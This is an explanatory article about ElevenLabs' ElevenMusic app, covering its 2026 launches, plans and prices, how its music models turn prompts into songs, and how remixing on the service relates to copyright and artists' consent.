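# ElevenMusic: ElevenLabs' app for creating, streaming and remixing AI music

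## The two launches of April 2026 and the product behind them

ElevenMusic is an app and website where people generate songs with artificial intelligence, listen to songs by other users, and remix them. Its developer, ElevenLabs, has headquarters in London and New York and is best known for synthetic speech. A user types a description, such as a genre, mood and subject, and gets a finished track with instruments, lyrics and vocals. Listeners can browse charts and playlists, as on an ordinary streaming service. ElevenLabs says on its help page *What is ElevenMusic?* that it built the product for "independent artists and music lovers".

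ElevenLabs launched ElevenMusic twice in April 2026. The iPhone app came out on April 1. On April 29 the company relaunched the service, on the web as well as the phone, as a place to stream, create and remix music. Both versions use a song-generating model that ElevenLabs released in August 2025 as Eleven Music. The two names are nearly identical, and press reports often confuse the model with the app.

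### From synthetic speech to songs

Investors valued ElevenLabs at $9 million in 2022, when it announced its first text-to-speech model, according to ElevenLabs (2026). In February 2026 it raised $500 million at a valuation of $11 billion. Sequoia Capital led the Series D round, and the valuation was more than triple that of a year before, according to Music Business Worldwide's *ElevenLabs launches ElevenMusic iOS app, taking on Suno and Udio on mobile*. More investors joined the round in the following months, bringing it to more than $550 million.

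On September 30, ElevenLabs announced that its employees had sold $300 million of shares at a price that valued the company at $22 billion, double its previous valuation. The money went to the employees rather than the company, according to Sacra's investor profile, *ElevenLabs*. *‘Let our people share in some of the value’* (Dina, 2026) reported that the company may list on the stock market within two and a half years.

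Music appears to explain little of this growth, judging from public information. ElevenLabs reported in May that its annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions and contracts, had passed $500 million, up from $350 million at the end of 2025. It attributed the increase to businesses that use its voice agents, software that talks with customers, for instance over the phone. Sacra estimates $700 million for November. ElevenLabs does not disclose how many people subscribe to ElevenMusic, as Music Business Worldwide's *ElevenLabs adds section-by-section song editing to ElevenMusic* noted in August, so the company's valuation does not show how well the app is doing.

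Mati Staniszewski, ElevenLabs' chief executive and co-founder, called the move into music "a natural progression" for an audio company when the model came out, and spoke of heavy demand from business customers and users. The Ukrainian outlet dev.ua, relaying a TechCrunch report on the app, gave a more defensive motive. It said ElevenLabs sees tools for music and other media as a way to grow and to protect itself against the "commercialization" of AI audio models. ElevenLabs already sells such models, so TechCrunch's point was almost certainly about commoditization, in which rival speech models become so good and so cheap that nobody can charge much for one. If that is the worry, a consumer service makes sense, because listeners and musicians who have built up a library and a following are less likely to leave than a developer who can switch to another supplier's model.

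### The model, the app and the relaunch

ElevenLabs released Eleven Music on August 5, 2025 (Business Wire, 2025). It already had licensing agreements with Merlin, which represents independent record labels, and the music publisher Kobalt. ElevenLabs' *What is Eleven Music?* defines the product as an AI model that makes music from written prompts. People used it through ElevenLabs' existing website and plans. Under ElevenLabs' *Eleven Music v1 Terms*, the free plan allowed 11 minutes of music a month, or three or four songs, with no downloads. The Starter plan allowed 30 minutes.

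In January 2026 the company released The Eleven Album, which artists made with the model, and in March it opened a Music Marketplace where people could publish and license songs they generated. The standalone app launched on April 1, several weeks after it appeared in Apple's App Store.

Sources date the launch of ElevenMusic to August 2025, April 1, 2026 or April 29, 2026. The August date comes from confusing the app with ElevenLabs' model, Eleven Music, whose name differs only by a space. Music Business Worldwide, a trade publication, described the April 1 app as the mobile release of a platform that had "debuted on the web last August". Its report on the relaunch, *ElevenLabs officially launches ElevenMusic as AI music creation and streaming platform*, says ElevenLabs announced "ElevenMusic" about eight months earlier, when the company in fact announced the model. ElevenLabs presented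 the April 29 relaunch as a launch, although people had been using the app for four weeks, so The AI Musicpreneur's *ElevenMusic*, a review on a site for musicians who work with AI, gives that as the launch date.

The mix-up matters most for the one large usage figure in circulation. When the Music Marketplace opened in March, before the app had officially come out, Staniszewski said people had created 14 million songs with Eleven Music. Music Business Worldwide repeated the number in an August article about ElevenMusic, as tracks created "on the platform", while Sacra attributes it to the API, which developers use to call the model from their own software. Whatever the true split between app and API, the 14 million songs don't measure the app's popularity. For the app itself, Roques (2026) reports more than a million songs a month in *ElevenMusic*, a Gizmodo download guide from October,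 but gives no source.

### What users found in April

On April 1, users could write a prompt and choose the song's length, its writing style and whether it had lyrics. Much of the app was for listening. It had stations and mixes for moods, named Focus, Energy, Relax, Late Night, Cosmic and Chill, and sections for top charts, trending songs and new releases. *ElevenLabs launches ElevenMusic for AI song creation on iPhone* (Çelebi, 2026) also lists live stations, ready-made albums and daily mixes. Users could remix each other's songs by having the model generate a new version, for example in another genre or tempo. Each remix counted toward the user's daily song limit.

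On April 3, Çelebi wrote that ElevenLabs might introduce royalties for musicians. By the end of the month, the company had announced the relaunch in *Introducing ElevenMusic*, which invited artists to publish original tracks or remixes and earn money from them, subject to thresholds and the platform's revenue. The AI Musicpreneur found three connected parts in the app: a discovery feed with a remix button on every track, a studio for generating songs, and a public artist profile that went live when a user published their first song. Generating a track took 30 to 60 seconds.

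ElevenLabs also said in its announcement that it had "over 4,000 independent and emerging artists already creating on the platform". The AI Musicpreneur's review gives the figure as more than 4,000 tracks, which looks like a mistake.

The relaunch came with an album, Eleven Album Vol. 2, whose eight tracks users could stream and remix. The performers included Justin Love, Kes and Danger Twins, the stage name of the songwriter Amy Stroup. The first volume had featured stars such as Art Garfunkel and Liza Minnelli, while this one featured songwriters and producers who had worked behind the scenes on major records. Its executive producer was Roahn Hylton, whose credits include work with Nicki Minaj and Ariana Grande. Hylton stressed that real artists had made the songs and real singers had sung them, unlike most of what a listener would hear on the service.

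There was still no Android app on October 20, when Roques listed only a web version and an app for iPhone and iPad. Android users can open the website instead.

### Plans and prices

The price of the paid plan, Pro, has not changed since the first launch, but subscribers now get fewer songs. ElevenLabs' undated help page, *Do I need to pay to use ElevenMusic?*, gives the same lower quotas that The AI Musicpreneur found. *ElevenMusic vs. ElevenCreative* (White, 2026), the company's own comparison of its music products, is the latest dated source to confirm the monthly price. It was published on November 23.

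| Date | Free plan | Pro plan | Price of Pro | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 1, 2026 | 7 songs a day | 500 songs a month, over 500 GB of storage | $9.99 a month or $95.90 a year | Music Business Worldwide |
| After the April 29 relaunch | 5 songs a day, 5 GB | 400 songs a month, 100 GB | $9.99 a month, or $7.99 a month if paid yearly | The AI Musicpreneur |
| Undated | 5 songs a day | 400 songs a month | Not given | ElevenLabs |
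| November 2026 | Free, quota not given | Quota not given | $9.99 a month | White |

A subscriber who paid monthly and used the whole quota spent about 2 cents a song in April ($9.99 divided by 500) and about 2.5 cents after the quota fell to 400, a rise of a quarter. On the yearly plan, the cost rose from 1.6 cents a song to 2 cents. Few people will make 400 songs a month, and someone who pays monthly and makes 20 spends 50 cents on each. Pro subscribers can also ask for up to four variations at a time. If such a request counts as one song against the quota, a single take could cost as little as about 0.6 cents.

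The free plan shrank more steeply, from about 210 songs in a 30-day month to 150. That is still a lot of free music, so the extras are part of the reason to pay. Those listed on the help page include stem separation (splitting a track into parts such as vocals and drums), cover art, listener statistics and the right to earn royalties.

The song quotas of five a day and 400 a month may no longer hold in December 2026, because the help page that lists them probably dates from before September. The page allows Pro subscribers ten downloads a month in WAV, an uncompressed audio format. On September 11, Mulliner (2026), in *Introducing Music v2.5, our best music model yet*, announced much larger allowances: five lossless downloads a day on the free plan and 400 a month on Pro. These download limits happen to use the same numbers as the song quotas, but they don't confirm that the quotas still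 apply. Roques reported in October that Pro removes the download limit altogether, which conflicts with Mulliner's figure, but ElevenLabs' announcement is the better authority on the company's own plan.

### Composition and recording

A recorded song normally involves two copyrights, one in the composition (the words and tune) and one in the recording of a particular performance. They often have different owners. Usually, songwriters and their publishers control the composition, and the performer or a record label controls the recording. When a second singer covers a song, the result is a new recording of the same composition, so the songwriter has a claim on both versions.

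ElevenLabs' first two licensing partners deal in different rights. Merlin handles recordings on behalf of independent labels, while Kobalt, a publisher, handles compositions. A label's permission to use a recording doesn't cover the songwriter's rights in the words and tune, so anyone who wants to use a whole song generally needs permission for both.

The distinction also applies to what people do inside the app. Someone who types in her own lyrics has written part of a composition, while the model supplies the tune and all of the sound. Someone who remixes a ballad as techno may keep the words and melody but none of the original audio, in which case the songwriter's rights are still relevant.

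### Releases from May to November 2026

ElevenLabs added to the service almost monthly after the relaunch.

- May 26: Music v2, a new model. It can change genre in the middle of a track and regenerate one passage while leaving the rest alone, according to Wieduwilt, in *ElevenLabs launches Music v2 with mid-track genre transitions and section-by-section composition*.
- June 18 to July 23: four smaller additions, called Mixes, Tools, Vocals and References. With Vocals, a user can keep the same singing voice across several songs.
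- August 13: Sounds, a free library of AI-made sounds and loops.
- August 25: Composer, an editor for working on a song section by section. Users can change the key of a chorus or the words of a verse and compare several takes before choosing one, as ElevenLabs' *Composer* explains.
- August 27: Muse, a co-writer that users talk to in conversation.
- September 11: Music v2.5, which became the default model, though Music v2 remains available. It arrived a day after ElevenLabs announced an agreement with Universal Music Group, which the company describes as separate from the model.
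- November 23: White's comparison of ElevenMusic with ElevenCreative, the company's production platform for businesses and content makers.

ElevenCreative is the other main source of confusion, because it can also turn a prompt into a full song with vocals. White says ElevenMusic is for people who want a song, while ElevenCreative is for people who need music for something else, such as a video, an advertisement or a game. Only ElevenMusic has Composer, Muse and the ability to remix other artists' tracks. White leads growth for ElevenMusic and has an interest in making it sound distinct, but the two products do have separate billing. An ElevenMusic subscription adds no credits to an ElevenLabs account, and users can't spend ElevenLabs credits in the app.

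Developers can also use a third product, the API. All three products ran on Music v2 in June, according to ElevenLabs' *ElevenMusic, ElevenCreative Music, and ElevenAPI*, but their prices differ widely. The Decoder's *ElevenLabs Music v2 promises opera-to-metal transitions without losing musical coherence* reported an API price in May of 15 cents per minute of music, or 45 cents for a three-minute song. An ElevenMusic subscriber who makes 23 or more such songs in a month pays less than that per song.

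## How a prompt becomes a song

When a user enters a prompt in ElevenMusic, software first expands it into lyrics and, at least in the API, a plan of the song's sections. A music model then turns that text into audio. ElevenLabs has published a good deal about the text but very little about how its models make the audio, so the description of that step below draws on two openly documented systems from other developers.

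### The description and the lyrics

The AI Musicpreneur's April 30 newsletter, *You can now earn from AI music legally*, describes the app's studio as it was at the relaunch. Users write a prompt or assemble one from keywords for genre, mood and energy. They can paste in their own lyrics, leave the lyrics field blank to have the app write them, or ask for an instrumental. A slider sets the length, up to five minutes on the free plan.

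The studio also had a "writing engine" setting, according to the newsletter. Its options were Deep, which used xAI, and Fast, which used OpenAI. Both companies make language models, so the setting probably affected only the lyrics, not the sound. No second source seems to confirm the setting. The newsletter's author had a close view of the product but is not independent, since ElevenMusic sponsored the issue and he calls ElevenLabs a partner. ElevenLabs does treat lyrics as a separate job. In *Eleven Music*, an update from the time of Music v1, the company reported improvements to its "lyric generation pipeline" but did not name the language model behind it.

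### The plan of sections

Developers who use the API can read and change the plan before the model makes any sound. ElevenLabs' *Composition plans* defines it, for Music v2 and v2.5, as an ordered list of up to 30 "chunks", one for each section of the song. A chunk contains:

- the section's name and lyrics, with short cues such as a guitar solo in curly braces
- its length, from 3 seconds to 2 minutes
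- up to 50 styles to include and up to 50 to avoid
- a setting for how closely the section should follow its neighbours.

The whole song can last from 3 seconds to 10 minutes. Lyrics can be in any language, but styles must be in English. The first chunk matters most because its styles set the genre and tone of everything after it, and ElevenLabs recommends listing at least six or seven there. In one of the company's examples, the styles for a 16-second verse include upbeat pop, a clear female voice, acoustic guitar, 120 beats per minute and C major, and exclude anything dark or unaccompanied. The plan can set the words, key and tempo, but it can't specify the melody's notes, so the model generates the tune.

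A developer can write a composition plan herself or have ElevenLabs' software draft one from a prompt. Drafting is free, according to ElevenLabs' *Create composition plan*, so she can revise the song's structure several times before paying for audio. She can also send only a prompt and let the model choose the structure.

Nishimura (2026), in *I Tried Out the New Ability to Generate Audio Data*, tested both steps with Music v2 in June. Nishimura asked for a ten-second instrumental in the style of city pop, a glossy Japanese genre. The software drafted a plan with a 3-second intro, a 4.5-second main groove and a 3-second ending, which totaled half a second more than requested. The file lasted 10.512 seconds. Two longer plans, of 32 and 45 seconds, produced files of 32.040 and 45.024 seconds. The excess is about what the MP3 format would add, since MP3 stores sound at this quality in blocks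 of 24 milliseconds. The files therefore matched the total length of their plans, though this doesn't show whether each section started on time.

ElevenLabs has not said whether the ElevenMusic app drafts the same kind of plan without showing it to users. The app probably does something similar, because it runs on the same models and its editor divides songs into the same kind of sections.

### From text to sound

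A digital recording is a long list of numbers that trace the shape of a sound wave. Three minutes of stereo, at 44,100 samples a second for each of the two channels, takes 15,876,000 numbers. Generating them one by one would be very slow, so music models work on a compressed version. Developers train two neural networks together, an encoder that compresses a recording into far fewer numbers and a decoder that rebuilds the sound from them. The model that composes the song produces only the compressed version, which the decoder then turns into sound.

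*ACE-Step 1.5* (Gong, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes an open music model whose encoder turns stereo sound at 48,000 samples a second into 25 frames a second, each with 64 numbers. The reported 1,920-fold compression is the drop in time steps from 48,000 to 25 a second. The count of numbers falls 60-fold, from about 17.3 million to 288,000 for a three-minute song.

Most music generators produce the compressed version in one of two ways, according to *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026). One is to predict tokens in sequence, as a chatbot does with text. The encoder matches each moment of music to an entry in a fixed codebook, which turns a song into a string of tokens. The model reads the prompt, the lyrics and all the tokens so far, estimates how likely each entry is to come next, picks one and repeats. The open model YuE2 uses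 25 tokens for each second of music and a codebook of 32,768 entries (*YuE2*, 2026), so a three-minute song takes 4,500 choices.

The other way is to start from random noise and remove it step by step. Engineers call this diffusion or, in a closely related form that both open models use, flow matching. In training, the developers take a real song in compressed form and blend it with noise:

blend = (1 − *t*) × song + *t* × noise

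Here *t* runs from 0, the clean song, to 1, pure noise. The network receives the blend, the value of *t* and the text, and learns to estimate the difference between the noise and the song. To make a new song, the program starts with pure noise and has the network estimate that difference. It subtracts a small part of the estimate, a fiftieth if there are 50 equal steps, and repeats the process on the result. Each step refines the whole song, so the ending can influence the beginning. Gong and colleagues trained a faster version of their model that needs four to eight steps instead of 50 and makes a four-minute track in about a second on a data-centre chip.

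Token prediction suits choices that build on one another, such as which chord comes next, while removing noise suits the fine detail of the sound. Many recent systems therefore use a language model to plan the song in outline and a noise-removing model to fill in the audio. Modrzejewski and colleagues call these systems planner-renderer hybrids.

ElevenLabs does not appear to have published the architecture of any of its music models. Its documentation covers the models' inputs and outputs. A plan made of chunks would work with either method or with a hybrid. The app takes 30 to 60 seconds to produce a track, but this doesn't show which method it uses, since that time may include writing the lyrics and queuing for a free machine.

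### YuE2 as an illustration

YuE2 uses both methods in a single model. It comes from a group that includes the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, and it has no connection with ElevenLabs, whose models may work quite differently. It makes a song in four steps:

1. From the lyrics and a description of the style, the model writes a score in ABC, a notation that spells out notes as letters. The score sets the tempo, key, chords and melody.
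2. It predicts the music tokens in sequence, guided by the text and the score. These carry musical detail that a score leaves out.
3. It starts from noise and produces the compressed sound, guided by everything so far.
4. The decoder turns the result into stereo audio at 48,000 samples a second.

*Music Circuit* (2026), a study of how style works inside the model, points out that a style word can act at each of the first three steps. Asking for jazz may change the chords in the score as well as the instruments that play them.

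YuE2's developers also tested whether writing a score first improved the songs. Music experts compared songs that the same model generated with and without a score. They preferred the song with a score in 49.3% of judgments and the song without one in 34.6%, and called the rest ties. The result doesn't carry over directly to ElevenLabs, whose plans are much looser than a score.

### Inpainting

Inpainting means regenerating one section of a track while the rest stays as it was. For example, the maker of a song might dislike only its bridge, which runs from 1:30 to 1:50 and leads into a final chorus that ends at 2:20. Following ElevenLabs' *Music inpainting*, a developer would store the song and send a new plan with three chunks. The first inserts the opening 90 seconds of the stored song unchanged. The second describes a new 20-second bridge, with its own lyrics and styles. The third inserts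 the final chorus, also unchanged.

The bridge has to fit the existing verse and chorus. If the verse ends quietly at 120 beats a minute and the chorus comes in with the full band, the bridge has to pick up the verse's pulse and build toward the chorus's key and volume. The context adherence setting controls how strictly the model follows the surrounding music. The default, high, keeps the new section consistent with that music, while low lets it differ more, presumably at the risk of an audible join.

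ElevenLabs doesn't explain how its model takes the neighbouring sections into account, but Gong and colleagues explain how ACE-Step does, using a feature called repainting. The model receives a compressed version of the existing song, noise that it will turn into the new music, and a mask that marks which frames to replace. For the 20-second bridge, that is 500 frames. Half of the network's layers compare each frame only with those nearby, which helps make the joins smooth, and the other half compare it with the entire song, which helps keep the rhythm and melody consistent. A model that strictly predicts tokens from left to right would have more trouble. It would already have processed the verse when it reached the bridge, but its developers would need a way to give it the chorus in advance.

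Extending a song is easier because the new music has to fit existing music on only one side. In ElevenLabs' example, a developer keeps 40 seconds from the middle of a techno track and adds a 30-second intro and a 30-second outro. The intro has to lead into the kept section but can begin in any way.

An engineer editing a recording by hand can cut the bridge, move it or turn down the drums without changing the rest, but she needs the singer back if she wants different words. Inpainting supplies the new words without a singer, but it replaces the whole performance in the chosen section, so the phrasing and the drums may change too. The shortest section the API will generate is 3 seconds, which makes inpainting imprecise for correcting a single word.

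With YuE2, a user can change a few notes in the score, and the model then generates the entire song again. This largely preserves the composition but produces a new recording, whereas inpainting keeps the old recording on both sides of the change. ElevenLabs says the kept sections stay exactly as they were, but there seems to be no independent test comparing them before and after an edit.

### From Music v1 to v2.5

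Music v1 could already make songs with or without vocals in many languages, and ElevenLabs promised them "in a matter of minutes" when it launched the model. It also worked from a plan, which in the August 2025 version of ElevenLabs' *Create composition plan* had one set of styles for the entire song, a list of sections and a limit of five minutes. The company later added inpainting to the API, and timestamps for every lyric.

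Most of what ElevenLabs says about the newer models rests on its own word.

| Company claim | Model | Independent test |
|---|---|---|
| One song can move from opera to heavy metal and back | v2 | None known |
| It can sustain fast rap and dense lyrics | v2 | None known |
| It can place sound effects inside a track | v2 | None known |
| Users can build a full song section by section | v2 | Nishimura: total lengths matched the plan in three short pieces |
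| Lyrics and vocals are more reliable across languages | v2 | Nishimura: one Japanese song, with some words misread |
| Melodies are richer and instruments sound more natural | v2.5 | None known |

The v2 claims come from ElevenLabs' *Introducing Music v2*. The new plan format gives some support to the claim about opera and metal, because it replaces the song-wide list of styles with a separate list for each section. A developer can therefore ask for a soprano in one section and distorted guitars in the next. But ElevenLabs also advises that the first section's styles set the genre for the whole song, which weakens that support. Only listening to many such songs would show how completely the model changes style.

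ElevenLabs' *Music* lists English, Spanish, German and Japanese as example languages. Nishimura's 32-second Japanese pop song "came out nicely", though with "some dubious parts". The model mispronounced some kanji, characters that often have several pronunciations, and Nishimura suggests rewriting such words in hiragana, a phonetic script. Without a Music v1 version for comparison, this one short song can't show whether v2 improved.

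The maximum song length and the sample rate increased after Music v2 came out. In May, The Decoder reported a maximum of five minutes and audio at 44,100 samples a second. Nishimura's files from June had 48,000 samples a second, and the documentation now lists a maximum of ten minutes.

ElevenLabs says Music v2.5 has the same capabilities as v2 but produces better audio and follows prompts more closely. Announcing the model for ElevenMusic, Mulliner called its songs "more layered and complex" but gave no scores or listening test results.

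### Composer, Muse and reference tracks

Few of the app's users will see a plan written in code, but Composer gives them much of the same control in a visual editor. According to ElevenLabs, they can start from a prompt, their own lyrics, an existing track or a blank page, and adjust each section's words, key, tempo, energy, instruments and length. Music Business Worldwide noted that the tool relies on an ability Music v2 already had. Users can also compare several takes side by side, which is useful because each take is a new performance and the first may well lose something they liked.

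Composer also lets users swap, double or extend sections. Moving finished sections around is much like editing by hand, except that the model can compose new music to connect them. ElevenLabs' API documentation gives an example of how this could work, in which a developer repeats a five-second guitar phrase and has the model write three seconds of "glue" between the two copies.

White says Muse, the conversational co-writer, "takes you from an idea to a finished track". ElevenLabs has not named the language model behind Muse or explained what it passes to the music model. Muse most likely turns the conversation into lyrics, styles and sections that a patient user could have written. If so, it makes the music model easier to direct but doesn't expand what the model can do.

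A musician who knows what sound she wants but can't describe it can upload a recording as a reference track. The model then generates a new track with a similar style, instruments and feel, with or without a written prompt. Mulliner's *Introducing References* gives the permitted length as 10 seconds to 5 minutes, while ElevenLabs' documentation for its main website says about 30 seconds. The feature is meant for music that users made themselves, and the software checks each upload for matches with other people's recordings before generating anything. Remixing another person's track is a separate function.

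The reference recording guides the sound of the new track, but ElevenLabs says the model does not copy it. The company also warns that results are less reliable when the request is far from the reference, such as when someone uploads jazz and asks for rap. Developers can set the reference's influence to one of four strengths. A reference attached to the first section also shapes every later section, including those without their own reference.

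## What a remix is on ElevenMusic

On ElevenMusic, a remix is a new track that the model generates from an existing one. A listener picks a song and asks for another genre, tempo or mood. ElevenLabs also mentions changes to the arrangement. The listener can then publish the result under their own artist name. In dance music, a remixer works with the original recording, whereas ElevenMusic's model may generate every sound from scratch.

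### What a remix takes from the original

Berklee Online's *What is remixing?* defines ordinary remixing as recombining the audio tracks of a recording to make a new or modified one. It traces remixing to Jamaica in the late 1960s, where DJs found that people liked dancing to instrumental versions of ska hits. Artists such as King Tubby and Lee "Scratch" Perry then added horn stabs and percussion. A remixer needs permission from the recording's owner as well as the songwriter, because she uses the original sounds.

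A cover uses only a song's composition, which still belongs to the songwriter, according to the music-making app BandLab. In the United States, anyone can release a cover of a published song for a set royalty without asking the songwriter, provided the new version keeps the song's basic melody and character. That permission doesn't extend to the recording, so the music distributor Too Lost warns that a cover licence is not enough for a sample or a remix.

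| Kind of reuse | What it takes | Composition touched? | Recording touched? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DJ remix | Parts of the original recording, rearranged, often with new parts | Yes | Yes |
| Cover | The words and tune, in a new performance | Yes | No |
| Sample | A piece of a recording, placed in a different song | Usually | Yes |
| Mashup | Parts of two or more recordings, such as one song's vocal over another's backing | Yes, in each song | Yes, in each song |
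| ElevenMusic remix with all-new sound | Some or all of the words and tune | Yes, if they remain recognizable | Probably not in the finished track |
| ElevenMusic remix that keeps the original vocal | The words, tune and sung performance | Yes | Yes |

ElevenLabs has not explained how much of the original audio is kept when a user presses the Remix button. Mulliner's *Introducing Tools on ElevenMusic* describes two related functions, both of which clearly use a finished track's composition. Unplugged turns the track into an acoustic version with the same melody and lyrics. Genreshift keeps the voice and melody and rebuilds everything else in another genre.

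It is less clear how Genreshift uses the recording. It might separate the original vocal from its backing and generate new instruments around it, much as a DJ would. Or it might generate a new vocal that sounds like the same singer, in which case the remix would contain none of the original audio.

A remix with all-new sound is legally closest to a cover, because US copyright in a recording protects the actual sounds, not imitations of them. But the model probably has to process the original recording to make the new version, and a court might treat that step as copying. A remix that changes the melody would also fall outside the US licence for covers. ElevenMusic therefore needs permission from the people whose songs its users remix, whichever method the model uses.

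### From listening to publishing

ElevenLabs presents listening, remixing and publishing as one loop. A listener hears a track in the feed, presses Remix and describes a new version. If she publishes the result, it joins the catalogue, where other people can play and remix it.

Users can publish with one button, including on the free plan, according to Wieduwilt's *How to Use ElevenMusic*. People can browse and listen without an account, but they need one to generate anything.

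PYMNTS's *ElevenLabs Opened a Music Store While Taylor Swift Lawyered Up* describes this arrangement as the main difference between ElevenMusic and the rival generators Suno and Udio, because ElevenLabs combines generation, distribution and revenue in "one closed loop". PYMNTS also calls the relaunch a pivot. ElevenLabs had aimed its August 2025 model at brands, agencies and studios that needed production music, but now wanted to attract ordinary listeners.

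According to ElevenLabs, the loop "turns passive listeners into active participants" and audiences into collaborators. Anyone who remixes a song is an active participant, but the company has not published what share of listeners make remixes or how often other people play them. Gizmodo's figure of more than a million songs a month doesn't separate remixes from songs made from scratch.

"Collaborators" seems too strong. Collaborators normally agree to work together, but a listener can remix a track without contacting the artist. ElevenLabs says remixing also gives artists "continuous feedback loops". An artist might learn something from hearing that listeners keep turning her folk songs into house music, but only if the app shows her those versions, and ElevenLabs doesn't explain in its announcement how it would.

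### Whose songs are in the catalogue

The artists in ElevenMusic's launch catalogue are probably people who make their songs with AI, which would explain why accounts of the catalogue seem to conflict. ElevenLabs spoke of more than 4,000 independent and emerging artists "already creating on the platform", and Billboard of about 4,000 human artists, while other reports described users remixing each other's AI songs. AlternativeTo's *ElevenLabs launches ElevenMusic, a new AI music generation platform* mentions both AI-generated songs and human artists.

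The best evidence is a sentence on ElevenLabs' help page: "Every track on the platform is built on our Music model." The company has little reason to exaggerate AI's role, since its advertising stresses independent artists. Its phrase "already creating on the platform" also suggests people using ElevenMusic's tools rather than bands supplying finished albums.

Anyone who publishes a song gets an artist page, so the 4,000 artists could include both experienced songwriters and people who had typed a single prompt. ElevenLabs has not said how it counted them. Permission to train a model on songs does not by itself allow the app to stream them, so the licensing deals with Merlin and Kobalt are not evidence that professional recordings fill the catalogue.

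Still, a track "built on" the model can contain a lot of human work. Users can write their own lyrics. They can also sing into a phone with a tool called Voice to Song, which keeps their melody, phrasing and words, corrects the pitch and timing, and adds a full arrangement. White says they can also upload a track they have produced and edit it section by section. If a user changes only the bridge of her band's recording, the result is mostly a human performance.

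The software directory uStack found some tracks in the app marked "Original recording" and others marked "ELEVEN REMIX". "Original recording" could mean a human performance or just the version that a remix started from.

If the help page is accurate, the model had a part in every track, but the share of tracks it generated entirely is unknown. A new listener could easily miss the model's involvement, because the App Store listing that ElevenLabs prepared for April 1 promised "emerging indie artists" and invited people to support independent creators, which many would take to mean conventionally recorded music.

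### The two Eleven Albums

Human contributions are clearest on the two albums that ElevenLabs commissioned or assembled itself. *Liza Minnelli, Art Garfunkel Join Artists Co-Creating Songs With ElevenLabs AI Tech* (Abdullahi, Harvey and Jungco, 2026) describes the first as a partnership between human musicians and an AI model.

Music Business Worldwide also lists Lei Swan, Poison Ivory, Stefano and Skye Louise among the performers on the second album, Eleven Album Vol. 2. Hylton, its executive producer, called the album a "healthy collaboration between AI and artists". He said real singers performed the vocals, but didn't specify who played the instruments or which parts the model generated. Given what the help page says about every track, people most likely wrote and sang the songs while the model generated some or all of the backing.

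Amy Stroup of Danger Twins described a process that would fit, in which a musician starts with a lyric or production idea and can then "actually hear it take shape". But she was talking about ElevenMusic in general, not about how she made her own track.

The volumes differ in purpose as well as in the fame of their performers. Vol. 1 came out before the app and showed that well-known artists were willing to work with the model. ElevenLabs designed Vol. 2 for listeners to remix, so its performers presumably agreed to that.

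It is less clear whether the first volume's performers agreed to let users remix their tracks, and ElevenLabs does not appear to have said. uStack found both albums in the app, and The AI Musicpreneur reported a Remix button on every track in the discovery feed. If the feed includes Vol. 1, users could remix Minnelli's or Garfunkel's tracks.

### Which rules apply

ElevenMusic has its own terms of use. ElevenLabs' *Music Terms*, last updated on October 9, 2026, seem to cover the app too, because they apply to the company's music models on its dashboard, its API and "other interfaces". However, some provisions clearly don't fit ElevenMusic, because the plans listed are for ElevenCreative and the API and have limits in minutes of music instead of songs.

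The Rundown AI's *Eleven Music at a glance*, an undated overview that seems to predate Music v2.5, describes community remixes as "permitted adaptations". It doesn't explain who permits them or which adaptations aren't permitted. Four difficult cases show what the known rules do and don't cover.

### A remix of a remix

Suppose Ana publishes a ballad with her own lyrics, Ben turns it into techno, and Chloe turns Ben's version into bossa nova. Chloe's track still has Ana's words and perhaps her melody, but it may have nothing that Ben added. Ana therefore has the stronger claim to credit, even though Chloe never heard her version.

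The service seems to allow such chains, since artists can publish remixes and every track in the feed has a Remix button. There is no public indication that Ana has to approve each new version. Since September, the app has blocked downloads of tracks that, in Mulliner's words, "reference other artists' songs", so it must keep some record of where a remix came from. But ElevenLabs has not explained whether listeners to Chloe's track see Ana's name, Ben's, both or neither.

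Suno has a clearer rule. According to its *Remix FAQ's*, every version links back to the original song, no matter how many times people remix it. ElevenLabs' *Music Marketplace* explains that a remix on the company's marketplace for licensed tracks, which is separate from the app, inherits the limits of the original's licence. ElevenLabs could apply a similar principle to credit on ElevenMusic.

Under the Music Terms, users on the free plan must credit ElevenLabs when they distribute a song, with a line such as "Created in collaboration with ElevenLabs". The terms don't require users to credit anyone else, including the first artist. They also don't specify what happens to Ben's and Chloe's versions if Ana deletes her ballad.

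### An uploaded song the user does not own

Under the Music Terms, a user who uploads a friend's demo to remix it must have all the rights needed to submit it. The Rundown AI describes a similar rule for ElevenMusic, covering every recording, sample, lyric, melody, voice and likeness that a user uploads. The user therefore needs the friend's consent, and crediting her is not enough.

Software enforces part of this rule. ElevenLabs says in its guide to ElevenCreative that it screens every uploaded reference track for copyright, and ElevenMusic's References feature runs a similar check. A search for matching recordings should catch a hit single but is much less likely to catch a friend's unreleased demo, because there may be no copy to compare it with.

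It could also miss a new performance of an old song. A user could sing a famous chorus into Voice to Song and receive a polished version with the same melody and words. The upload might not match any existing recording, and no one else owns her singing, but the composition still belongs to its songwriter. The Music Terms forbid users from submitting a substantial or distinctive part of a song's lyrics. They have no equally specific rule for melodies, which fall under the general promise about rights.

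The Music Terms don't include a procedure for removing a remix of a stolen song. The friend could still send ElevenLabs a copyright complaint, and US law gives online services a strong reason to act on complaints about material users post. A complaint would help her after the remix was published, if she found it.

### A remix the first artist dislikes

Cases where nobody has broken a rule are harder. For example, a songwriter might publish a quiet song about her father's death, and a stranger might turn it into a party track.

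An artist may have no chance to refuse remixes of her song. In its announcements, ElevenLabs does not mention a setting that turns off remixing for a song. The company almost certainly needs some permission from artists to offer remixing, and they most likely give it by publishing on the service. If so, an artist who wants listeners but no remixes would have to avoid ElevenMusic.

Other services ask more directly:

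- Suno gives users a switch for each song. Suno's *How do I enable or disable Remixes?* explains that remixing is on by default for new songs but off for those made before May 21, 2025.
- Deezer's Remix Lab requires the artist's consent, according to Constantin (2026), in *Deezer launches a remix tool that does not use AI*. Fans there rework songs with ordinary editing tools.
- Spotify's AI remix tool uses only artists who opt in, as Hypebot's *Believe, TuneCore Artists Can Opt Into Spotify’s AI Remix Tool* (2026) reported in October.

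ElevenLabs plans to limit a separate remix platform with Universal Music Group to participating artists (ElevenLabs, 2026). An unknown musician on ElevenMusic may therefore have less say over remixes than a Universal artist will have on that platform.

Once the party version is public, the Music Terms help the songwriter only if that version breaks some other rule. The terms prohibit songs that infringe someone's rights, promote hatred, incite violence or are obscene, among other things, but they don't prohibit songs in bad taste.

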